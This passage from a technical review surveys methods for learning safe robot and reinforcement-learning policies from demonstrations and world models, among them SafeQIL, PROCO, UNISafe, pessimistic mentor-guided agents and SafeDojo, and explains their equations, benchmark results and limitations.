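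CoCoRL can infer which policies are acceptable without a model of the environment, but it still has to find a good one among them. Lindner and colleagues calculated it exactly from known dynamics in small grids and searched for it by trying out controllers in the driving simulator. On a real road, those trials could be dangerous.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

Two methods from 2026 work without recovering the demonstrators' constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object that earlier methods penalize whole trajectories too heavily. These methods multiply the probabilities that each step is safe, so a trajectory of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be safe, scores only 0.37. Under this scoring, an agent that has made one possibly unsafe move gains little by returning to safety.

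Their method, SafeQIL, judges individual steps. A network called a discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s came from the demonstrations rather than from the agent's own attempts. The reward for each step then combines the task reward with a penalty for unfamiliarity:

$$R = \phi(s)\, r_{\text{task}} + (1-\phi(s)) \log \phi(s).$$

With a task reward of 1, a state with φ = 0.9 gives 0.89 and a state with φ = 0.1 gives −1.97. An agent that strays can therefore increase its expected reward by returning to familiar states. SafeQIL learns a *Q-value* for each action, the total future reward expected after taking it. To keep the agent from overestimating rewards in unfamiliar states, training lowers any Q-value there that exceeds the estimate for the closest demonstrated state.

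Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. They compared SafeQIL with several methods, including VICRL, the constraint-inference method from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and an ordinary learner that ignored safety. Each cell below gives the average reward per episode, then the average cost.

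| Task | Human | Ordinary learner | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push a box with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

SafeQIL reduced the ordinary learner's cost by 30% to 92%, but it never came close to the human drivers, who had no violations and earned more reward on three of the four tasks. VICRL was safest at circling, where the constraint is a simple boundary, but among hazards it incurred more cost than the learner that ignored safety. Results also varied widely between training runs. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost of 70 had a standard deviation of 73 over three runs.

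More demonstrations did not reliably help. With 320 demonstrations instead of 40, SafeQIL's cost rose from 34 to 44 on the goal task and from 57 to 77 on the box task. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's style changed between recording sessions, so the demonstrations showed conflicting actions in similar states. They did not test this, but such inconsistency would be a serious problem for any project that needs many hours of recordings from many people.

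SafeQIL also needs a simulator. Each training run takes a million steps in the environment, during which the agent has to enter unfamiliar states to learn that they are bad. The discriminator also can't distinguish dangerous states that the demonstrators avoided from safe states that they happened to miss, so it penalises both.

### Generating the missing violations

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, train the policy without interacting with the environment. Their method, PROCO, works with recordings that contain few or no violations. In such data, a state can be safe when recorded and still lead inevitably to an accident. For example, someone collecting robot data may stop the robot just before it hits an obstacle. The last recorded state contains no collision, but at that speed the robot would have hit the obstacle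 without the intervention. An algorithm that treats every recorded state as equally safe will learn to drive the robot into such states.

PROCO fits several dynamics models to the recordings, then uses a large language model to write a cost function in Python. The language model receives a plain description of the rule, such as "within 0.3 metres of a hazard is unsafe", and an explanation of what each number in the robot's observations means. Someone has to know the rule and be able to state it, because PROCO does not infer it from behaviour.

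PROCO instructs the language model to write a cautious function that also marks states close to a violation. It then checks that the function marks all of 100 recorded unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the recorded safe samples. In one task, the first version used a hazard distance of 0.3 metres and marked only 2% of the safe samples. After feedback, the language model widened the distance to 0.6 metres, which marked 40%, and then settled on 0.45 metres.

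The dynamics models next predict what would happen if the agent took slightly altered actions from recorded states. PROCO keeps the predictions that the cost function marks as unsafe, and uses them to estimate

$$V(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t),$$

where h is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. V(s) is the worst violation that lies ahead if the agent acts as safely as possible from state s. If it is positive, even the best policy cannot prevent a violation. An existing offline algorithm then learns a policy from the real recordings, using V to steer away from such states.

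PROCO predicts only one step ahead because errors grow with longer predictions, so its cost function needs a wide margin around hazards. A robot half a metre from a hazard may be unable to come within 0.3 metres of it in one step, but it can come within 0.45, so a one-step prediction may detect the danger only with the wider margin. The contractors in the apple arena provided a similar margin when they drew a reward of −10 before the agent reached the edge.

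Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks after removing the unsafe samples from the training data. They scaled costs so that a score of 1 or less, equivalent to a cost of up to 10 per episode, counted as safe.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks with a safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR, an offline safety algorithm | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
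| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

Behaviour cloning on only the safe samples still failed the safety threshold on every task. PROCO made FISOR far safer but cut its reward by almost three quarters. An average cost score of 0.60 still means a cost of about 6 per episode, although the stated goal is zero. The instruction to be cautious and the feedback on the cost function both mattered. The average cost score was 1.51 without the instruction and 1.45 without the feedback.

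Xue and colleagues proved that adding PROCO to an algorithm cannot make its policy less safe by underestimating the danger of recorded states. The proof does not guarantee that the finished policy is safer. On a task where a two-legged robot has to stay below a speed limit, two other offline algorithms were safe on their own, with costs of 0.00 and 0.39, but their costs rose to 2.08 and 2.83 with PROCO.

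Unlike the other methods here, PROCO needs no simulator to train its policy, but its data may be easier to learn from than a careful person's demonstrations. The 100 unsafe samples used for checking would be real violations outside a simulator. The "safe" datasets also come from robots that often broke the rules, with the unsafe samples deleted afterwards. The remaining samples can include states one step from a violation, which gives the dynamics models data right next to the unsafe states. A careful demonstrator might stop much further away and leave the models without that data.

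## Treating what the world model does not know as dangerous

A world model trained without examples of accidents still produces a prediction when a planner simulates one. The prediction tends to resemble the training data, so if the recordings are safe, the predicted outcome is likely to look safe too. This is why the video model that Xu and colleagues tested showed a cup in the gripper after the real gripper had dropped it. Researchers call such errors *hallucinations*. Unlike the blurred, flickering apples in Rahtz and colleagues' arena, a hallucinated image can look normal, so a person judging it has no reason to object.

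*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a toy car that has to avoid two regions of a map, a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training recordings never show the car inside the rectangle. When the world model predicted a drive into the rectangle, the imagined car went in and then teleported to a safe part of the map, so a planner using this model would rate driving into the rectangle as harmless.

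To address this, they treat a prediction as dangerous whenever the model lacks the data to support it. They build this rule into a latent safety filter, a method two of them developed earlier to prevent accidents that the world model can predict.

### The worst moment on the best path

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) designed latent safety filters for accidents that are easy to see but hard to describe in equations. In their main example, a robot arm handles an open bag of Skittles and must not spill any. A camera image shows clearly when sweets are on the table, but it is much harder to tell when a bag that is still full is moving in a way that makes a spill inevitable.

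"Latent" refers to the compressed list of numbers, z, into which the world model encodes each observation. People label the recorded images that show a failure, and a small network, the failure classifier, learns from these labels to give every latent state a margin ℓ(z). The margin is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The filter then needs a safety value for each state:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

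where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. As in PROCO, but with the sign reversed, V(z) is the worst margin ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can, so a negative value means that a failure is unavoidable.

Suppose the robot is holding the bag still, with a margin of 0.8, and can either yank it or lift it gently:

| First action | Margin | Second action | Margin | Worst margin |
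|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yank | 0.3 | Yank again | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Yank | 0.3 | Slow down | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Lift gently | 0.7 | Yank | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lift gently | 0.7 | Lift gently | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After a yank, the sweets are still in the bag and the margin is positive, but the value of that state is −0.2 because even slowing down ends in a spill. After a gentle lift the value is 0.6, so the value of the current state is min{0.8, max(−0.2, 0.6)} = 0.6. Taking the minimum prevents positive margins from offsetting a violation. If the calculation added margins instead, yanking and then slowing down would score 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive despite the spill. ReQueST and DROPJ have this problem, since enough reward can outweigh a violation.

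A real robot has too many latent states for such a table, so reinforcement learning inside the world model trains one network to approximate V and another to choose the safest action. When a person or a task policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state and checks that state's value. If the value is above a small threshold (0.3 on the robot), the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the safest action. With this threshold, the filter would block the yank and allow the gentle lift.

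In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one failed attempt, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the safety value turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the rate of knocking over a red block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

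For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues first trained a policy to use a dangerous grip. People sealed the bag's opening from the inside so that nothing could fall out, then demonstrated lifting the bag by its closed end. With an open bag, this policy often spilled about 85% of the contents. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, though about a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still ended in one. In all but one of those runs, the robot spilled less than 5% of the contents.

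The filter was trained on 1,000 trajectories of random movement, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets on the table. These real spills were training-time violations, though minor ones. If the bag had held something dangerous and the recordings had contained only the careful lifts, the failure classifier would have had no failures to learn from, and the world model would have had no examples of spills from which to learn to predict them.

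### Adding uncertainty to the list of failures

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, extends the filter to dangers that don't appear in the recordings. It adds an ensemble of five to ten small networks to a trained world model. Each network learns from the same recordings to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. It predicts the centre and spread of a bell curve. As in ReQueST's ensemble, the networks' predictions tend to differ where data are scarce.

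Their disagreement is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which UNISafe has to separate from randomness in the environment. It does so by subtracting one measure of spread from another:

$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k),$$

where f₁ to f_K are the predicted curves and H, the Rényi entropy, measures how spread out a curve is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions combined, and the second is the average spread of each prediction on its own.

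Suppose two networks predict how far a block will slide. If both predict 0 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, they agree on how random the result is, and u is 0. If one predicts 0 cm and the other 4 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is about 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two such networks. But the variance of the combined predictions is larger in the first case (9 compared with 5), so a filter based on total variance would rank the first case as more dangerous, even though the networks disagree only in the second.

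UNISafe measures the uncertainty of a transition (a state and an action) because a hallucinated state can look familiar. When the toy car teleports, for example, it lands in a part of the map that many recordings show. When Seo and colleagues instead checked only whether the predicted state was familiar, the filter recognised just 56% of the states in which the car was unsafe.

UNISafe decides how much uncertainty is too much by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold using recordings held back from training. For a real robot playing Jenga, the researchers held back 30 trajectories and found, for each one, the level of uncertainty that 90% of its steps stayed below. They ranked these 30 levels and used the 28th smallest as the threshold ε. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, its level is equally likely to take any of the 31 possible places in the ranking,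 so the chance that it is no higher than ε is at least 28/31, or just over 90%.

Finally, UNISafe replaces the margin in the safety value with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\},$$

where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds ε. Because the safety value looks ahead, the filter can block an action that is itself familiar but leads to unfamiliar territory a few steps later. If even the safest available action is too uncertain, a further rule tells the robot to stop and call for a person.

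### From a toy car to a Jenga tower

In the simplest test, the toy car had to stay out of two strips at the edges of the map, and all 1,000 training trajectories were safe. UNISafe correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. In about 97% of test drives, its safest actions kept the car safe. The filter learned to avoid a danger that was unlabelled and absent from the training trajectories, but the task made this fairly easy because the strips missing from the trajectories were also the dangerous ones.

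A second test shows how much a few violations in the data can help. The car had to avoid a circle in the middle of the map. The researchers started with 1,000 trajectories from an expert controller that always steered away in time, then added varying numbers of random trajectories, some of which hit the circle. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50.

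| Random trajectories added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With only safe data, the ordinary filter was no better than guessing, while UNISafe scored 0.84. Ten random trajectories brought UNISafe most of the way to its best score. With 500, the ordinary filter caught up because the uncertainty measure had little left to add.

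The block-plucking task is closer to real robotics. A simulated arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top one lands on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 trajectories from the task policy, including failures. The researchers also trained a version on 1,500 successful trajectories alone, in which every failure was out-of-distribution. They tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

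| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Training on successes alone reduced failures only from 41% to 28%, about as much as the ordinary filter, which was trained on failures. UNISafe reduced failures further by combining known failures with uncertainty, but one run in five still failed.

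A real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random trajectories that did not touch the tower. For the main comparison, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down, and let a filter override them. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with the ordinary filter, even though the ordinary filter had a more cautious threshold.

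This is the strongest result for UNISafe. It shows that the filter can interrupt known bad sequences, but not how often it would let a robot finish the task, because all the replayed actions came from failed attempts. The blocks were always in the same arrangement, too. The robot tolerated a change in the target block's colour but stopped when the scene was very different.

Seo and colleagues also compared the filter with a simpler method, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward while the task policy is learning. With this method, the policy can still choose an uncertain action if the predicted reward is high enough. A policy trained this way failed in 63% of block-plucking runs, and in 95% when the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe to the same policy reduced these figures to 26% and 36%.

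### What the calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction gives UNISafe a mathematical guarantee that limits false alarms but not missed dangers. In the Jenga case, the guarantee is that for at least 90% of new trajectories from the same source as the training data, at least 90% of steps will fall below the threshold. A threshold so high that the filter never flagged anything would also satisfy this guarantee.

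The researchers could not calibrate for missed dangers because that would require examples of them, and by definition the recordings contain none. How many unfamiliar dangers the filter catches depends on how often the ensemble disagrees about them. Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, as ReQueST's reward models can agree on a wrong score. If all five networks predict that a leaning tower will stay up, u is low and the filter treats the tower as safe.

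A stronger guarantee about false alarms can make the filter less safe. The researchers considered requiring every step of a familiar trajectory to fall below the threshold, instead of 90% or 95% of them. A single noisy estimate then raises the threshold. They found that this version let through too many unfamiliar transitions, so they chose the weaker guarantee.

The guarantee also applies only to trajectories that resemble the calibration recordings. A new task policy or a different operator may produce different trajectories, and the filter itself changes what the robot does. The world model can mispredict even a familiar transition. The guarantee covers only the uncertainty threshold, not the safety value or the choice of safe action, which reinforcement learning may have learned imperfectly. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the system as a whole has no safety guarantee.

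### The price of caution

Treating the unknown as dangerous also blocks actions that are unfamiliar but harmless. In block plucking, this left more runs unfinished. When UNISafe filtered a policy trained to imitate 200 safe trajectories, failures fell from 44% to 15%, but timeouts rose from 4% to 28%. Success rose only from 52% to 57%, so most of the prevented failures became timeouts. That result is worthwhile for a surgical robot, but not for a warehouse robot handling cardboard boxes.

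How cautious the filter is depends on how it measures uncertainty and on its threshold. A version that did not separate missing data from randomness failed slightly less often than standard UNISafe (18% compared with 20%), but timed out in 28% of runs instead of 8%. In the toy-car test with safe data only, lowering the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states that the filter accepted from 93% to 85%. Raising it by 0.3 did far more harm, reducing the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

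Sometimes the designer has to specify which unknowns are harmless. In the test with the circle, the car could safely drive off the edge of the map, but UNISafe would have penalised this because no recording covered that area. The researchers therefore used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A developer with only camera images and no list of harmless places could not do this.

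Missing data can make a filter too cautious even without an uncertainty measure. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on recordings in which the toy car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classed a state as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. An ordinary filter therefore overestimates safety when the recordings lack hazards and underestimates it when they lack escape manoeuvres. Recordings from demonstrators who never get close to danger lack both.

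### Building the constraint into the plan

A filter corrects actions after something else proposes them. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, instead builds the safety requirement into the search for a plan. A standard MPC planner samples many action sequences and ranks the unsafe ones last, so if every sample is unsafe, it can't determine whether a safe plan exists. Younger's planner starts from a sampled plan and simplifies the problem around it into one that a solver can solve exactly. It then repeats the process from that solution.

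A network predicts the distance to the nearest hazard, and h is that distance minus a safety margin. Every step of the plan must satisfy

$$h(z_{k+1}) \ge 0.95\, h(z_k),$$

so an agent one metre outside the margin may get at most 5 cm closer in one step. The nearer it gets, the more slowly it may approach.

On two simulated navigation tasks, 21% of the planner's episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for sampling planners given the same computing time. This difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when Younger pooled the results from all six world models trained for the main planning horizon. The planner did earn higher rewards when it planned 20 or 30 steps ahead. It could also report that it had found no safe plan near the current one. This could serve as a signal to stop, but Younger has not yet added a fallback.

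The experiments also show that too much caution can cause accidents. On the more crowded task, a safety margin of 10 or 20 cm reduced violations from 37% to 13%, but a margin of 50 cm raised them to 43%. At 50 cm, the planner found no acceptable plan on about a quarter of steps and had to carry out an unacceptable one.

The method assumes that the recordings include violations, as about nine in ten did on the crowded task, so it does not solve the problem of safe-only data. It also needs observations that include the distance to the nearest hazard. Younger points out that the planner enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment, so a plan could satisfy every constraint while depending on an escape that the model hallucinated.

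### Assuming the worst plausible world

None of these filters and planners comes with a proof that it will avoid unfamiliar dangers. No such proof is possible for an agent that learns only from its own experience. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt. Theorists have therefore studied agents that can call on a *mentor*, a person or trusted controller who acts or gives advice when the agent is unsure.

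*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that weights many possible world models by the probability that each is correct, given everything observed so far. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

Suppose the agent can take a familiar road, worth 0.5 in every model, or a new bridge:

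| Model | Weight | Reward for taking the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| The bridge is slow | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| The bridge collapses | 0.03 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would expect a reward of 0.96 from the bridge and cross it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models, whose weights add up to 0.97. The worst case for the bridge is then 0.9, so this agent also crosses. With β = 0.98, it must include the third model, which lowers the worst case to 0, so it takes the road.

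The agent hands control to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor could get much more reward than the agent's own pessimistic plan would, or when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it needs the mentor falls towards zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

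$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here w(μ) is the initial weight of the correct world model μ. The proof uses a copy of μ that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit the observations equally well, so the copy's weight stays a fixed fraction $c_E$ of μ's weight. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

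Designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. UNISafe can miss a danger if all its networks predict the same harmless outcome, but here the set of models always includes one in which E is disastrous.

The theorem assumes that the set of world models the agent considers includes both the correct model and its pessimistic copy, which requires that a program with limited time or memory could recognise E. Rewards in the real environment must always exceed some positive minimum, so that zero is worse than any real reward. The mentor must also avoid causing E, since the theorem covers only the agent's own actions.

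The required pessimism can be extreme. If the correct model starts with a weight of 0.01 and its copy with a thousandth of that, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Demonstrations help because watching the mentor for a long time raises the weight of the correct model before the agent takes over. But nobody knows these weights in advance for a real task. The agent can also be computed only with very simple sets of models, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

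The guarantee also applies to harmless and useful actions. Under similar conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take any action that the mentor would never take. It can still do better than the mentor by choosing more wisely among the mentor's actions. If the mentor flips a coin between two actions and one earns twice as much reward, the agent learns to choose that one more than half the time.

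### Limiting both catastrophes and requests for help

An agent that asked for help at every step would be as safe as its mentor but would save no labour. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can avoid catastrophe while asking less and less often. In the paper's model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over T steps.

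Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of requests for advice falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, so that advice about one group gives no information about the others. The agent can't ask about most groups, so it has to guess, and the small risks from these guesses add up to a near-certain catastrophe.

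The positive result needs extra assumptions, and the algorithm behind it resembles a safety filter. The agent keeps a weighted set of policies that the mentor might be following and usually acts on one drawn from that set. It queries the mentor at random times to update the weights. It also queries the mentor before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The random queries keep the number of mistakes low, and the queries in unfamiliar situations limit how bad a mistake can be.

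Suppose n numbers describe each situation and the agent acts for T steps. Plaut and colleagues proved that, leaving out constants and logarithms, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe exceeds the agent's by at most about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the agent asks for help at most about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ times. As T grows, both the difference between their chances and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrink towards zero.

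Both bounds weaken quickly as situations become more complex. If one number describes the situation, then after a million steps the gap is about 0.01 and the agent has asked on about 10% of steps. With ten numbers, the gap is about 0.5 after the same number of steps, and the agent has asked on 72% of them. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would then take about 10⁴² steps. These are worst-case figures, and real tasks may be easier. But the latent states in Nakamura and colleagues' simulated experiments contain hundreds of numbers.

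The most important assumption, *local generalisation*, is that when the agent uses advice from a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Near a cliff, "walk forward" is good advice two steps from the edge and fatal one step later, so L has to be large, and the bound on the gap grows in proportion to L. The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Finally, the theorem only compares the agent with the mentor, so it guarantees little about safety unless the mentor is almost perfectly safe.

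The first study dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where one action can permanently rule out others. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks for help again falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the agent starts with no knowledge and can ask a mentor for help from the first step. Plaut and colleagues leave the case of an agent that starts with recordings to future work.

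## SafeDojo: training a robot policy inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (June 2026) trains a robot policy to avoid collisions and lets it practise only inside a world model. Uncertainty-based filters, by contrast, correct a policy's actions while the robot runs but leave the policy unchanged. SafeDojo's policy is a *vision-language-action* (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. Its world model is an *action-conditioned video model*, which generates the camera images that should follow from a proposed series of movements.

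### Practising in generated video

Most VLA policies learn by imitation, so they handle unfamiliar situations poorly. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. None of its demonstrations contained a collision, and when the piece hit the stick, the policy kept pushing until time ran out.

WMPO corrects such habits by reinforcement learning in generated video. The policy outputs eight actions, the video model generates the eight frames that should follow, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next eight actions. A classifier labels each attempt a success or failure, and the training algorithm makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. After training, the policy lifted the piece, realigned it and tried again, which no demonstration had shown. On four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 33.6% to 47.1%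 with 128 recorded attempts by the policy, and to 57.6% with 1,280.

The video model had to be trained on recordings that included failures. It was first trained on a large collection of recordings of mostly successful robot attempts, and it did not portray failures faithfully until Zhu and colleagues trained it on the policy's own attempts. They collected 128 attempts on a real robot with a policy that succeeded 53% of the time, so about 60 probably failed. Training the policy in the video model then raised its success rate to 70% over 30 trials.

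*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic procedure with more protection against errors in the video model. On a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, it raised a weak starting policy's success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of attempts in the environment reached only 44.6%. But WMPO and WoVR both reward only success, so a robot that knocks over a milk carton on the way to its goal earns the full reward. SafeDojo adds a cost for such collisions.

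### Scoring an imagined rollout

SafeDojo starts with a policy trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations. Its imagined rollouts run in chunks of eight steps, with up to 30 chunks for a short task and 64 for a long one. Each action is seven numbers, six for how the gripper moves and turns and one for how far it opens.

Two networks score each rollout. A success classifier estimates the probability that the task is complete in each predicted frame. A much smaller contact predictor takes a compressed description of the scene before each chunk and the eight proposed actions. For each action, it estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle. The rollout's reward r is the average success score over all steps, and its cost c is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities.

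Averaging only the highest probabilities prevents many safe steps from lowering the score of a rollout that contains a brief collision. Suppose the robot touches an obstacle for eight steps out of 240, and the predicted probability of contact is 0.9 during those steps and 0.02 at all others. The average over the whole rollout would be 0.05, but the average of the 16 highest probabilities would be 0.46.

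The contact predictor judges each chunk from the current scene and the proposed actions, without using the predicted frames of that chunk. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) calls this kind of network an implicit model because it predicts a violation directly. An explicit model predicts the future, which is then checked separately for violations. The SafeDojo researchers compared several inputs to the predictor on one task. The trained policy completed 48% of episodes without a collision when the predictor received the current scene and the proposed actions, and 36% when it received only the predicted future. Supplying all three raised this to 50%, but the policy completed slightly fewer tasks overall and took longer, perhaps because prediction errors made the scores noisier. The implicit predictor still depends on the video model, which generates every scene after the first chunk.

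### Updating the policy and the safety weight

For each starting scene, the policy produces 16 imagined rollouts, and the training algorithm compares them with one another. It first expresses each rollout's reward and cost relative to the rest of the group:

$$A^r_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad A^c_i = \frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}, \qquad A_i = A^r_i - \eta A^c_i.$$

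The update makes the actions in a rollout more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The safety weight η has the same role as λ in the constrained formulation. Before each policy update, the algorithm adjusts it according to the average predicted cost $\bar c$ and a budget of 0.2:

$$\eta \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \eta + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\}.$$

The following example uses invented numbers and four rollouts instead of 16. Suppose η is 0.2 before the update. The average cost is 0.3, which is 0.1 over the budget, so η rises by 0.005 to 0.205.

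| Imagined rollout | r | c | Aʳ | Aᶜ | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task, hits the obstacle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.795 |
| Completes the task, no contact | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 1.205 |
| Fails, hits the obstacle | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1.205 |
| Fails, no contact | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | −1 | −0.795 |

The update favours the safe completion most, but it also makes the completion with a collision more likely. That would change only if η rose above 1, which would take about 160 updates at this pace, and SafeDojo trains for 20 to 100 updates. Success can therefore outweigh a collision, as in ReQueST and DROPJ.

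SafeDojo scales reward and cost separately, a method it takes from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026). If the algorithm instead computed r − ηc and then scaled the result, the divisor would depend on η. Raising the weight of one constraint would then also change the influence of the reward and of any other constraints.

Separate scaling also has a drawback, because it measures cost only relative to the group. If all 16 rollouts hit the obstacle and have the same predicted cost, $A^c$ is zero for all of them and the update depends on success alone. If all 16 are almost perfectly safe, tiny differences in cost count as much as the difference between a collision and a near miss would in another group.

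The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that training with an adjustable weight is no substitute for a safety filter. In SafeDojo, violations during policy training happen only in generated video, but the trained policy acts without a safety filter.

### More completed tasks, similar numbers of collisions

The SafeDojo researchers tested their method on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A robot arm carries out 16 tasks, such as putting a carton of milk in a basket, with other everyday objects as obstacles. On Level I the obstacle stands near the target object, and on Level II it blocks the arm's path. Each level has 800 episodes, 50 per task. SafeDojo trained only on Level I, so Level II tests whether it can avoid obstacles in new positions.

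All the methods in the table started from the same imitation policy. AEGIS, Hu and colleagues' safety filter, estimates the shape and position of the main obstacle and adjusts any action that would make the robot hit it. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provokes varied unsafe behaviour, then uses constrained reinforcement learning to discourage it. It has no world model, so it learns from attempts in the simulator. A "safe success" is an episode in which the robot completes the task without touching the obstacle.

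| Method | Level I: success | Level I: safe success | Level I: no collision | Level II: safe success | Level II: no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% | 43.4% | 70.6% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 30.5% | 88.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 49.5% | 75.9% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% | 46.1% | 68.3% |
| WoVR | 50.6% | 37.6% | 59.5% | 44.0% | 74.3% |
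| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 49.6% | 73.8% |

On Level I, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 53.25%, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, the best of the other methods. The difference is 66 episodes out of 800. SafeVLA avoided collisions almost as often, so SafeDojo's lead came mainly from completing more tasks. On Level II, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 49.62% and SafeVLA's was 49.50%, a difference of one episode. SafeDojo had more collisions there than SafeVLA, and slightly more than WoVR, which has no safety constraint.

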